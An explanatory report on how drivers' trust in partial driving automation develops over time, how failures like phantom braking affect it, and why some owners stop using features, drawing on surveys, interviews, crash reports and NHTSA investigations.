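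In the Netherlands, where the vehicle authority approved Full Self-Driving in April 2026, drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch it on. The training may correct some false beliefs at the start, but it cannot keep drivers awake months later.

Another update, version 14.3.3, began reaching some North American owners in June 2026. Basenor's *Tesla Admits Driver Monitoring Change Was Never Documented*, a post on a vendor's blog, says it improves gaze tracking, especially in low light, so drivers get fewer unnecessary prompts. A drop in alerts after this update would not necessarily mean drivers were paying more attention. The post also says Tesla often changes its monitoring without mentioning it in the release notes, so researchers may not know which safeguards a driver had at a given time.

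## Whether trust keeps rising after the first months

The trials with borrowed cars ended while drivers' trust or distraction was still changing, so it is unclear how long either trend would have continued. In Utah, average trust was still rising when drivers returned the cars after six to eight weeks. In the Volvo trial, two of the three groups were much more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second two weeks than in the first two.

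Average trust could keep rising as drivers cover more miles without incident, or it could level off once they know the car. The average could also hide opposite trends, with some owners growing more trusting while others lose confidence. To find out, researchers would need the same owners to rate their trust repeatedly over a year or more, and neither of Virginia Tech's long recording studies focuses on how trust changes.

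The evidence below comes mostly from owners who answered questions once, often after years of use. They can describe their current trust in the car and how they remember it developing. But nobody measured their trust at the start, and people who have grown comfortable with something may misremember their early doubts.

### The IIHS survey of regular users

For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 owners by phone and online in 2021, about 200 each for Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot. They excluded people who never or almost never used their system. They asked whether drivers ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself without watching the road, and which activities drivers did at least sometimes with the system on and with it off.

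| | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had owned the car for more than 25 months | 48% | 30% | 59% |
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Ate, system on / off | 65% / 30% | 43% / 34% | 46% / 31% |
| Texted, on / off | 49% / 14% | 19% / 10% | 44% / 18% |
| Looked away for more than a few seconds, on / off | 54% / 12% | 22% / 10% | 44% / 19% |
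| Took both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds, on / off | 44% / 5% | 15% / 8% | 40% / 14% |
| Thought texting was safe, on / off | 60% / 2% | 14% / 2% | 32% / 3% |

All three groups reported doing more of these things with the system on. Their beliefs about safety often changed even more than their behaviour. Almost no Super Cruise user thought texting was safe while driving unassisted, but most thought it was safe with the system on, and 56% said the system helped them text better.

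When IIHS announced the results in 2022, it described the 53%, 42% and 12% as people who were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, which may overstate what they did. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only 44% of its users said they at least sometimes did so for more than a few seconds. So some of the 53% of Super Cruise users must have felt comfortable letting the car drive while usually keeping a hand on the wheel.

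Many also associated this comfort with particular roads. Among Super Cruise users who were comfortable not watching, 95% named free-flowing traffic on limited-access highways, 10% named stop-and-go traffic, and 5% named bad weather. Autopilot users were less selective. Of those comfortable not watching, 51% named major roads with traffic lights and 43% named low-speed local roads.

Nearly half of Autopilot users (48%) had needed to intervene suddenly because the car did something unexpected, compared with about a quarter in each of the other groups. Most regular users evidently kept using the system despite such experiences, though the survey excluded anyone who had stopped.

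### What regular users thought of the safeguards

Among Super Cruise users, 90% had received an attention reminder, compared with 84% of Autopilot users and 62% of ProPILOT Assist users. Most of those reminded said they had been doing something else at the time.

Lockouts were also common. Among Super Cruise users, 44% said the system had once shut off and would not restart during a drive, as did 39% of Autopilot users. ProPILOT Assist had no lockout feature. The true figures are probably lower, because 20 respondents described ordinary disengagements, such as when rain interfered or they steered manually. Nine Autopilot users said the car had failed to detect their hands on the wheel. Drivers clearly caused other cases, including two Super Cruise users who let go of the wheel to pick up food they had dropped.

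The survey asked only whether a lockout had ever happened. In the month-long trial with borrowed Teslas, most lockouts came in the first week. Many owners may also have had theirs while learning the system, so the figures are not evidence that drivers still trigger lockouts after years of use.

Drivers generally approved of these safeguards. In each group, 56% or 57% thought reminders were extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention, and no more than 22% of those who had received one found it at least somewhat annoying. Lockouts were less popular with people who had experienced them. More than half of those drivers were at least somewhat annoyed, and 32% of the Autopilot users among them thought lockouts were extremely helpful, compared with 43% of all Autopilot users. The helpfulness questions referred to "drivers" in general, so some respondents may have approved of the safeguards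 for other people. A few admitted to fooling their own car's monitoring, for example by strapping a water bottle to the wheel.

### Differences between the cars and between their buyers

The three groups of owners differed in gender and age. Men made up about 70% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users but only 52% of ProPILOT Assist users. About 61% of Super Cruise users were 55 or older, while a quarter of Autopilot users were under 35. Mueller and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences from those of the cars' designs.

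Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users reported texting at similar rates when driving unassisted (14% and 10%), but at very different rates with the system on (49% and 19%). This rough comparison suggests that Super Cruise users were not unusually distracted drivers in general. Age and sex alone cannot easily explain a gap that appears mostly when the system is on.

Buyers may still differ in how they respond to automation. Someone may pay extra for hands-free driving because they want to use their hands for something else. As in the Volvo trial, easier roads may also explain some of the difference between driving with the system on and off.

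More of Autopilot users' habits seem to predate their use of the system than is the case for the other users. When driving unassisted, 20% of Autopilot users said they at least sometimes took both hands off the wheel for a few seconds, compared with 5% of Super Cruise users and 9% of ProPILOT Assist users. Also, 8% of Autopilot users watched videos while driving unassisted, compared with 4% of the others.

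Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist both required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so permission to drive hands-free cannot explain why 42% of Autopilot users but only 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable not watching the road. Cooperative steering, which only ProPILOT Assist had, might explain some of the difference. IIHS also suspected that marketing contributed. Advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song, and the name "Autopilot" suggests a more capable system than "ProPILOT Assist" does. Marketing can affect both what owners believe and who buys the car, so it may be impossible to completely separate the effects of the product from those of the buyer.

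How people took the survey probably does not explain why Super Cruise users reported so much risky behaviour. Ninety percent of them answered by phone, compared with a third of Autopilot users. People are probably less willing to admit to an interviewer that they text at the wheel, so phone interviews should have lowered the Super Cruise figures.

Length of ownership does not explain the differences between groups well either. Super Cruise users were more comfortable than Autopilot users, even though a third of them had owned their car for a year or less, compared with only 12% of Autopilot users. Comparing new and long-term owners of the same system would be more informative. Mueller and colleagues collected the data for this comparison but did not report it.

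Design and marketing probably explain much of the gap between Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users, while differences between buyers seem to matter more for Autopilot.

### How Tesla drivers describe their trust

Interviews can show how owners think their trust developed. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers over Zoom in early 2022, for 78 minutes on average. The drivers had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months. Most had also used FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving, for an average of eight months among those who reported it. The researchers recruited them through social media groups and personal referrals. Because 91% were men and 30% were engineers, they were probably more enthusiastic and knowledgeable than most owners.

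On a five-point scale, 93% of the drivers said they trusted Autopilot, including 55% who chose the top answer, and nobody distrusted it. For FSD Beta, 42% trusted it and 36% distrusted it. This difference suggests that the drivers were not simply expressing loyalty to Tesla. They had used FSD Beta for less time, which is one possible reason for the gap, but it also attempted harder driving, and Tesla had warned them by email that it might do the wrong thing at the worst time.

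The interviewers asked whether trust had changed over time, but the paper quotes example answers without reporting how many people said it rose or fell. One driver trusted Autopilot more the more they used it. Another had come to know "all its strengths and the weaknesses" and now trusted it much more. A third found it frightening at first because the default following distance was very short, and relaxed after increasing it.

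Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also used software to count how often words about experience appeared near words suggesting high or low trust. It found 95 pairings with high trust and two with low trust. These counts are probably weaker evidence that experience builds trust than the quotations are, partly because words suggesting low trust were rare throughout the interviews. Across all topics, the software found 1,127 pairings with high trust and 69 with low trust. Its list of trust words also included "distracted" and "comfortable", which people can use without meaning trust. When the researchers repeated the count for feeling safe and unsafe, experience was associated almost equally with both, at 134 and 133 pairings.

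### Drivers who say they overtrust the system

The driver quoted in the paper's title volunteered that they overtrusted Autopilot and used it too liberally. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker do not report how many others said the same, but several drivers described relying on Autopilot heavily. One used both hands to open a packet of antacids while the car drove. Another no longer kept a foot near the brake, reasoning that in an emergency the car would usually already be slowing. A third felt "safe enough to become complacent" on the highway.

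Ninety percent of these drivers knew that Autopilot required them to keep their hands on the wheel, and 79% knew that it did not make the car autonomous. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that understanding the system accurately does not guarantee using it properly.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, drew a different lesson from the survey of regular users, saying that early adopters "still have a poor understanding of the technology's limits". Both interpretations could be right, since some owners may think the car can drive without supervision, while others know they should watch it but have rarely had a problem after looking away. Training might help the first group, but it would do little for owners who already know the rule and ignore it.

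One interviewee's account suggests that camera monitoring might keep such drivers from doing other tasks. This driver had written a whole email while driving a Model X, knowing that its cabin camera was not monitoring them, but said they could not do so in a Model 3 because its camera was. This is only one anecdote, but it compares the same person in two cars with different safeguards, which the survey of separate owner groups could not do.

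In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 99 of the same interviews, so their results are not independent confirmation. They examined whether drivers felt safe when the car did what they wanted. In seven of the 26 passages where drivers described feeling safe about braking, the car had not braked as they wished. Some felt safe because they were ready to intervene, including one who kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. An owner who reports feeling safe may therefore trust their own ability to correct the car rather than the car itself.

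*Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?* covers newer users, in contrast to the long-term owners. Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) lent a Tesla to ten people for one working week of highway commuting and interviewed nine of them afterwards. All ten already owned cars with ACC. Only two of the nine correctly said that the system could not respond to roundabouts, intersections or red lights, and four thought it could handle all three. Their training had not covered these situations, and most did not learn about them from a week of highway driving. The long-term owners answered different questions, so the two studies do not show how much a typical driver learns between the first week and the second year.

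Some of the growth in owners' trust may also come from better software rather than greater familiarity. After two years, many owners were driving with a noticeably different system from the one they started with.

### Kyle Shanahan's crash

Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers football team, had used Autopilot for nine years when he crashed his 2023 Tesla Model S in July 2026. DeMattia reports in *'It's Always Your Fault'* that he was driving at about 20 mph in Palo Alto when his phone slid off his lap. As he tried to pick it up, the car crossed into oncoming traffic and hit a Mercedes. Shanahan had a concussion and several broken bones, and the other driver was unhurt.

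At a press conference in August, Shanahan said that the car was on Autopilot, but that he did not know whether the system had malfunctioned or he had accidentally switched it off while turning round (Dubow, 2026, *49ers coach Kyle Shanahan plans to coach the exhibition opener*, Associated Press). *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, a later Carscoops article, said he had wrongly assumed the system was on, but his quoted remarks do not establish this.

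NBC Sports' *Kyle Shanahan says his tesla was on autopilot before accident* (2026) quotes Shanahan as saying that at 20 mph on Autopilot he had "zero worries" and "so much trust in that stuff". If he switched Autopilot off by accident, which a small movement of the wheel can do, he may have been relying on a system that had already returned control to him. If the system malfunctioned, he was not watching when it did. In both cases, his trust probably made him more willing to look away.

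He also said he normally wouldn't take his eyes fully off the road, and people reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars too. The crash shows that a driver can have very high trust after nine years, but not that his trust was still growing, since it might have been just as high in his second year. He also drove more than one car over those nine years, since the one that crashed was a 2023 model, and he may have carried his trust over from an older Tesla.

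### The national trend

Trust in assistive technology has risen among American drivers as a whole, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. drivers’ perceptions and attitudes toward vehicle automation, 2019–2025*. The foundation asked the same questions in a nationally representative survey each summer and analysed answers from licensed drivers aged 16 and over who had at least some familiarity with vehicle automation. Over the period, drivers also came to think assistive technology safer and to prefer more of it, with their preferences moving towards Level 2. However, they became less comfortable with the idea of riding in robotaxis or fully automated private cars.

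This trend compares different people over time, so it does not show how an individual owner's trust changes. When a household answered in several years, the foundation randomly kept only one response. That is a sensible way to measure national opinion, but it removes the repeated answers that might have shown how people changed.

National trust could rise even if no driver's trust changed. Suppose owners of partial automation rate their trust at 4 out of 5 and everyone else rates it at 2.5. If owners grow from 10% to 30% of drivers because people who already trust the technology buy it, the average rises from 2.65 to 2.95. Better cars and wider publicity could also raise trust among people who have never used the systems. New buyers could raise the national average even while long-term owners become more sceptical.

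### Whether trust rises, levels off or splits

Trust ratings cannot keep rising at their early rate for long, because the scale has a maximum. In Utah, average trust rose by half a point over six to eight weeks, to 3.75 out of 5. At that rate, the average would reach 5 within another five months. More than half of Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's interviewees had already given Autopilot the highest trust rating. Ratings may therefore level off while drivers continue to become more relaxed, for example by moving a foot further from the brake.

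Nordhoff and Hagenzieker describe a 2017 framework by Ekman, Johansson and Sochor in which trust starts too high or too low, adjusts to the system's actual competence, and then stays fairly stable until an incident reduces it. The interviews fit the idea that trust settles, but not the assumption that it settles at an appropriate level, since some experienced drivers trusted Autopilot highly and still misused it.

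Some evidence also points to a split among drivers. Even these enthusiastic users were divided on FSD Beta, although differences in the roads they drove could explain some of that. The IIHS survey asked drivers who had received a reminder while doing something else whether it changed how often they did such things. Among Autopilot users, 36% said they did them less often as a result, while 19% said more often. The figures were 34% and 10% for ProPILOT Assist, and 7% and 10% for Super Cruise. If these answers are accurate, similar feedback made some drivers more careful and others less so, and an average would hide much of this.

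Trust among regular users most likely rises during the first months and then stays high, with large differences between drivers. The evidence is weak because it leaves out many people who did not become regular users. For every seven owners it surveyed, IIHS turned away about three who never or almost never used their partial automation. Some may have lost trust in it, and others may never have properly tried it.

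## What failures and false alarms do to trust

Nearly half of the regular Autopilot users in the IIHS survey had needed to intervene suddenly, yet all of them were still using the system. These drivers may have lost little trust, or lost it and later regained it. The effect probably depends on what went wrong, since some failures frighten drivers, others only annoy them, and some pass unnoticed.

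### Four kinds of trouble

In phantom braking, the car brakes when it shouldn't. The commuter in the Mach-E feels the car slow down, sees nothing ahead, and presses the accelerator to override it. The main danger is being hit from behind, because the driver following her has no reason to expect her to brake.

A false alert is a sound or message that prompts the driver to do something unnecessary, without affecting the car's motion. For example, the borrowed Teslas prompted people to apply force to a wheel they were already holding. These alerts are a little distracting and somewhat annoying, and they give drivers reason to doubt the next alert, but not the steering or the brakes.

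When the system disengages unexpectedly, the car stops steering or controlling its speed, and the driver must take over at once. Many of the volunteers in the IIHS video study didn't notice when this happened. Drivers who don't notice keep trusting a system that is off, so the disengagement doesn't affect their trust until the car drifts.

In a near miss, the car responds too late to a real hazard, or not at all, and the driver brakes or steers to avoid a crash. This is strong evidence that the car needs supervision. It also shows the driver that they can catch a mistake, which may be reassuring.

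Engineers can often reduce false alarms only by making the car miss more real hazards, and vice versa. Ford, for example, had the Mach-E ignore some stationary vehicles to avoid phantom braking. Drivers notice nearly every instance of phantom braking but may never encounter a hazard that the car ignores. False alarms may therefore reduce trust more than their danger warrants, while a more serious weakness may not affect trust at all.

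### How trust falls and recovers

The standard account is that trust falls sharply after a failure and recovers slowly. It goes back to John Lee and Neville Moray's *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992). Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, using either automatic or manual control, and rated their trust as they went. Trust dropped when the researchers introduced faults, then gradually recovered. Lee and Moray modelled trust at any moment as depending on its earlier level, how well the plant was running, and whether a fault had occurred.

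In *The More You Know* (2020), Kraus and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated cars. They ran two experiments in which people rated their trust several times during an automated drive. In the first, the car asked everyone to take over at one point, and one of two groups also experienced a malfunction. Trust rose early in the drive, dipped after the takeover request or the malfunction, and recovered as the car continued without errors. In the second, participants who had been told more about the system beforehand showed no dip in trust after a malfunction.

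These results can't show how long recovery takes on real roads. Trust recovered within a single simulated drive, so "slowly" here means over minutes. The cars were also highly automated, whereas a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road already, so a problem may surprise them less. Nobody could be hurt in the simulator, and participants may have expected the experimenters to make something go wrong. A parent driving with children may take much longer to trust a car again after it brakes suddenly in front of a truck.

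A simple rule shows what the standard account implies over many drives. Let T be a driver's trust, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A good drive raises T by a(1 − T), a fixed fraction of the distance left to complete trust. A failure lowers T by bT, a fixed fraction of the trust the driver had. Suppose a new owner starts at T = 0.5, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.3 (all invented values).

The first good drive raises trust by 0.025, to 0.525, and later gains are smaller because trust is closer to its maximum. After 20 good drives, trust is 0.82. One failure then reduces it to 0.57, which undoes most of the progress. The driver needs about 17 more good drives to return to 0.82, which takes more than eight working days for someone who drives to and from work.

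Drivers who trust the car most also lose the most and take the longest to recover:

| Trust before a failure | Trust after it | Good drives needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | About 5 |
| 0.82 | 0.57 | About 17 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | About 37 |

Under this rule, trust also levels off without reaching 1. If each drive has a probability p of a failure, average trust settles where the expected gains and losses are equal, at (1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + pb]. That is 0.76 with one failure in 20 drives, 0.94 with one in 100, and 0.99 with one in 1,000. A driver of the most reliable of these cars would trust it almost completely when a failure came, which is the situation Krikorian warns about.

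Jeevanandam and Jain used an equation of the same general form for their 16 simulator drivers. In their model, trust one second from now is a multiple of current trust, plus a constant, plus an adjustment if the car is in a construction zone. The automation never failed, though participants didn't know it wouldn't. The model therefore describes how trust changes when the road looks harder, and doesn't include an estimate of b. Its parameters differed between drivers, so a single a and b for everyone would be unrealistic.

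The rule's design also favours the complacency view. The effect of every failure on trust fades after enough good drives, and T is a single number for the whole car, so a modelled driver can't learn that the car is bad at one particular thing. If real drivers learn lasting and specific lessons from failures, the rule is wrong in an important way.

### What drivers do around a takeover

Researchers have studied the seconds around a takeover on real roads in much more detail than the days after it. Morando and colleagues based their 2021 model of glances on 290 occasions when a driver switched off Autopilot on a highway. Before switching it off, drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving than they did afterwards. Their most frequent off-road glances were downwards or to the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of those lasted more than two seconds. They did not make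 up for this with longer looks at the road.

None of these 290 moments was critical, and the driver chose when each one happened. The study therefore shows how attention changes when drivers take back control by choice, not after a fright. It still provides a useful baseline. If a failure reduces trust, drivers should look away less the next time they use Autopilot, and researchers could count how many drives pass before the long glances return. The model covers only the time around each switch, so it can't be used to count those drives.

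Wang and Zhou (2026) compiled a much larger collection of takeovers in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the system switched off to ten seconds after. About two-thirds of the clips involve the carmaker's own system, and the rest involve openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add themselves.

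Most of these takeovers are weak evidence about trust, because in about 60% of the clips the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping for something like a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded these and kept 6,206 cases in which the car was just staying in its lane or following traffic. A blind second labelling of 325 clips agreed with the first only 79% of the time, so the sorting involved some judgment.

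When drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, which suggests that the driver's own action usually switched it off. Unexpected disengagements seem to be uncommon when the car is closing on traffic. In a subset of 308 such takeovers, only 12 had no recorded pedal or steering input around the takeover, and some of those drivers may have pressed a cancel button. The subset provides little evidence about lane centring that drops out in a curve.

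The researchers measured danger with time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind a truck and closing at 5 metres per second has a time-to-collision of six seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than it had in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. The most dangerous moment therefore tends to come when the driver is already in control, so drivers may remember a near miss as closer than it was when they stepped in.

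To find out what prompts drivers to take over, Wang and Zhou also modelled how people brake just after a takeover and compared this with how the assisted car had approached the vehicle ahead. When the car was closing in faster than the model predicted a person would at that distance, the driver was more likely to take over within the next quarter of a second. Drivers seem to step in when the car brakes later than they would. Some of these cars might have stopped safely without the driver, but the clips can't show whether they would have.

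Taking over early may prevent a crash, but it can also affect trust because the driver doesn't find out whether the car would have handled the situation. They may count the event as a failure, and if they take over early each time, they won't see the car succeed in those situations and so have no reason to revise that belief.

Some of the takeovers were alarming. The researchers reviewed 749 cases with small safety margins, unusual motion, or strong reactions, and 323 of them involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of these 323, time-to-collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In about 30%, a vehicle visible in the video was missing, late, or inconsistent in the recorded data. Another 82 cases involved someone cutting in. The researchers picked these cases for being extreme, so the figures do not show how often such events happen.

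The dataset contains no trust ratings, and each clip ends ten seconds after the system switches off. But the clips identify the driver, and drivers contributed an average of seven drives each, so researchers could check whether people take over earlier in drives after a close call. That would be a direct sign of lasting caution. The results may not apply to other drivers, because many of these drivers are enthusiasts who shared their recordings with an online community.

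### Phantom braking in Teslas and Hondas

Phantom braking has produced the largest public record of failures. In February 2022, NHTSA opened investigations into Tesla and Honda. The Tesla investigation began with 354 complaints and covered an estimated 416,000 cars (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). The Honda investigation began with 278 complaints, including six alleged crashes, and covered about 1.7 million Accords and CR-Vs (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022).

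The two investigations concern different technology. Tesla's problem occurred only when the driver was using cruise control, Autopilot, or Full Self-Driving, so an owner who lost confidence could avoid it by driving manually. Honda's involved automatic emergency braking, which also operates during manual driving. The Honda complaints are therefore evidence about trust in a safety feature, and only indirectly about trust in partial automation.

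In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded the main Honda investigation to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the investigation then covered about 3 million cars. NHTSA has also been investigating the Honda Insight and Passport, and its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists eight injuries in those models.

| | Tesla Model 3 and Y | Honda Accord and CR-V | Honda Insight and Passport |
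|---|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | 695,000 | About 3 million | 295,125 |
| Complaints made to NHTSA | 1,182 | 1,294 | 106 |
| Reports from all sources, without duplicates | 25,900 | 2,876 | 475 |
| Alleged crashes | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Status | Closed in June 2026 without action | Engineering analysis, apparently still open | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |

The counts can't show which company's cars brake falsely more often. Most of the Tesla reports came from the company itself, which had 25,731, about 22 for every complaint to NHTSA. Complaints also depend on publicity. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the document that closed the Tesla case, notes that complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation, and related news stories. Owners who had dismissed a sudden slowdown may have reported it after learning that it was a recognized problem.

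Tesla owners typically described braking that cut their speed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds on the highway, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions and said the events posed a low hazard, but that closing the case did not rule out a defect. Reports have since fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025, and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla released software in early 2022 to address the problem, which probably explains part of the fall. Some owners may also have got used to the braking, sold the car, or permanently switched off the features.

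When phantom braking occurred, owners usually pressed the accelerator to override it. Many feared a rear-end crash, according to WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation*. The complaints are much less informative about what owners did in the following weeks, and they don't show how long drivers stayed alarmed. People complain when they are upset, and NHTSA has no reason to ask them six months later whether they trust the car.

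NHTSA reports that many Honda owners who complained said dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them the braking was normal. Honda suggested that some customers might not understand the system and its limits. An owner who believes the dealer learns that the braking will probably happen again and has good reason to stay wary, while one who doesn't may stop trusting the company as well as the brakes.

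Honda's later explanation was also confusing. On 24 July 2026, American Honda told dealers in its *Product Update* (2026) that "software programming issues" might cause unexpected deceleration in 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs, and offered new software. A week later, it reissued the bulletin without that admission, and said the software would "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how much the car slows down. An owner who hears that Honda has found and fixed a fault has reason to trust the car more straight away, while one who hears only about a better driving experience may have to find out over many drives whether the unexpected braking has stopped.

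Drivers outside the United States have also reported sudden braking. Eleven drivers in France filed a legal complaint over it in 2026, and the transport ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults (Topalidou, 2026, *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*).

### Wary everywhere or only at the bridge

vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11721817* (2026) reproduces a complaint from the owner of a 2021 Honda Accord that brakes suddenly at two places in the owner's town where a bridge casts a dark shadow on the road. At one of them, the car behind almost hit the Accord. The owner knows where the failure happens and has a plausible idea of why. The July update doesn't cover 2021 models, so this knowledge may remain useful for some time.

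A Tesla owner in Austin told NHTSA that a Model Y on Autopilot braked repeatedly for no reason on both two-lane roads and freeways. A driver who experiences this can't pick out places to avoid, so it makes sense for them to trust the car less everywhere.

The Accord owner could also draw the wrong lesson. If the car reacts to dark shadows in general, being wary only at those two bridges is too narrow, because the car might also brake at an unfamiliar one, while being wary on every road is too broad. The owner should ideally expect unneeded braking wherever there is a sharp shadow, but drivers can work that out only if they guess the cause correctly.

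The update rule can represent local caution if each driver has separate trust values for different situations. Suppose the commuter's trust is 0.82 both at a shaded bridge and on the rest of her route, and the car brakes for the shadow. Her trust at the bridge falls by 30%, to 0.57. Elsewhere it falls by a fifth as much, to 0.77 (the fifth is also invented). About five good drives restore her trust on the rest of the route. Her trust at the bridge recovers only if she leaves the system on there and the car doesn't brake for the shadow. If she takes over there every morning, her trust stays at 0.57 even after a software update fixes the problem.

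Asking the driver a single question about her trust in the whole system would miss most of this, because her answer might return to normal within days even though she now takes over at the bridge every morning.

The drivers in the Dutch study by Walker and colleagues may have become wary both of specific situations and of the system in general, since their trust fell most for the curves where the cars had struggled but also fell for night driving, which they had not tried. A better test would compare how often drivers use the system and where they look before and after a failure, both at the site of the failure and elsewhere on the same route. Studies that record GPS and video over many months could do this.

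### When a rescue makes drivers more confident

A driver who successfully corrects the car's mistake should trust the car less and may become more confident in their own ability. Lee and Moray suggested that people choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves, which implies that a successful correction should make a driver more inclined to drive manually.

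Supervising a car may work differently, because drivers may leave the automation on when they trust their own reactions. One Tesla driver interviewed by Nordhoff and Hagenzieker felt safe "because I can take over at any time". Another thought Autopilot's highway mistakes happened slowly enough for a driver to grab the wheel in time, and held the wheel only "to appease the system".

Confidence of this kind may help explain why three-quarters of the drivers in the same interviews agreed that there were "no safety issues with Autopilot", even though one participant said that "you have to babysit the car". Drivers who are used to correcting the car may not think of its mistakes as a safety problem. They would then rate their trust highly even after correcting many small mistakes, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they had never seen the system fail.

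Some of this confidence is reasonable. A driver who has corrected the same drift in the same curve 50 times has good evidence that they can do it again while paying the same attention. They have much weaker evidence that they can catch rarer, more sudden failures. A driver who would miss one in ten of the system's serious mistakes still has a 35% chance of catching the first ten, and by then might feel certain of catching the next.

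A driver's success in correcting the system's mistakes also depends on how attentive the driver was at the time. A new owner with both hands on the wheel may easily step in when the car brakes late, decide that its mistakes are manageable, and start to watch less closely. The driver will then be less attentive at the next failure than during the earlier successes.

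## Why some owners stop using the features

Some owners respond to clumsy steering or repeated false alarms by leaving the feature off. Surveys of regular users, such as the one IIHS ran in 2021, leave these owners out.

Distrust is one reason owners leave a feature unused. They may also dislike a warning sound, not want to pay for a subscription, or not know that the car has the feature. Automatic emergency braking and other safety features are usually on by default and act only when there is danger, so a driver has to switch them off to stop using them, whereas ACC and lane centring work only when the driver starts them. According to IIHS (2024), most people who use safety features leave them on all the time, while most drivers use partial automation only occasionally.

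### Trust in one feature at a time

A driver may give up one feature and keep another in the same car. *Driver trust in five driver assistance technologies following real-world use* (Kidd, Cicchino and colleagues, 2017) provides early evidence of this. Fifty-four IIHS employees drove one of four recent models (a Toyota Prius, a Honda Civic, an Audi Q7 or an Infiniti QX60), some of them for several weeks. Over four months they covered 33,584 miles and filed 354 daily reports, which recorded any collision warnings.

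Afterwards they rated their agreement with five statements about trusting each feature, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The researchers averaged the five answers into a score, where 0 is neutral.

| Feature | What it does | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Side-view assist | Warns of vehicles in the blind spot | 0.98 |
| Forward collision warning | Warns that the car may hit something ahead | 0.71 |
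| Adaptive cruise control | Holds a speed and a following distance | 0.67 |
| Lane departure warning | Warns that the car is leaving its lane | 0.53 |
| Active lane keeping | Steers to keep the car in its lane | 0.20 |

Drivers trusted the steering feature least. Their score for it is closer to indifference than to distrust, since a driver who agreed with one of the five statements and was neutral about the rest would score 0.20.

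Trust in the same feature also varied between cars. The Honda's ACC scored 0.30, compared with 0.72 to 0.93 for the others, and more than 80% of the complaints about it were about how it functioned or performed. Honda drivers reported a forward collision warning in 70% of their daily reports, compared with 18% for the Audi, 15% for the Infiniti and 10% for the Toyota. Yet trust in forward collision warning did not differ significantly between the cars. Drivers may have thought many of the Honda's warnings were reasonable, or a few weeks may have been too short for irritation to build. With about 13 drivers per car, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

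The study is now mainly of historical interest, since the cars are a decade old and the drivers worked for a road-safety organisation. However, the later *Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure* (Reagan, Cicchino and Kidd, 2020) found a similar order. Volunteers tried five cars with both ACC and lane centring, and trusted the ACC more in all but one. Most of their uncomfortable moments came when lane centring struggled with ordinary road features, such as hills and intersections. According to Automotive Fleet, they were neutral on average about whether the automation improved the drive, but rated it better when they thought the steering was smooth and the car detected lane lines consistently.

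Ebinger, Neuhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Which partially automated driving function do drivers prefer?*, ran two field studies on public highways with a total of 132 drivers. Drivers' trust generally rose over time, and in one study it corresponded to how much they used the automation. Drivers in that study also trusted ACC more than lane-keeping assistance, even though they had more trouble operating the ACC. Awkward controls therefore seem to put people off less than doubts about the steering. This may be because drivers can feel through the wheel when the car steers slightly differently than they would, but may not notice or mind a slightly different following distance.

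The other study included automatic lane changing, which drivers trusted least. Interviews suggested that drivers liked lane keeping less than ACC because it seemed less reliable, and lane changing less because it seemed less useful. A driver who is happy to change lanes themselves might leave automatic lane changing off even if it worked perfectly.

### Safety features that drivers switch off

Researchers can observe some disuse by checking a car's settings. In 2016, IIHS checked 983 cars from nine makes that owners had brought to dealers for service. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reported that 51% had their lane systems switched on, compared with at least 90% for other crash avoidance features.

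In *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) repeated the exercise in 2023 with 2,384 cars at ten dealerships around Washington, D.C. They checked only systems that keep the driver's last setting when the car restarts. Nearly all the cars had lane departure prevention, which steers or brakes lightly if the car drifts out of its lane. Unlike lane centring, it does not steer continuously.

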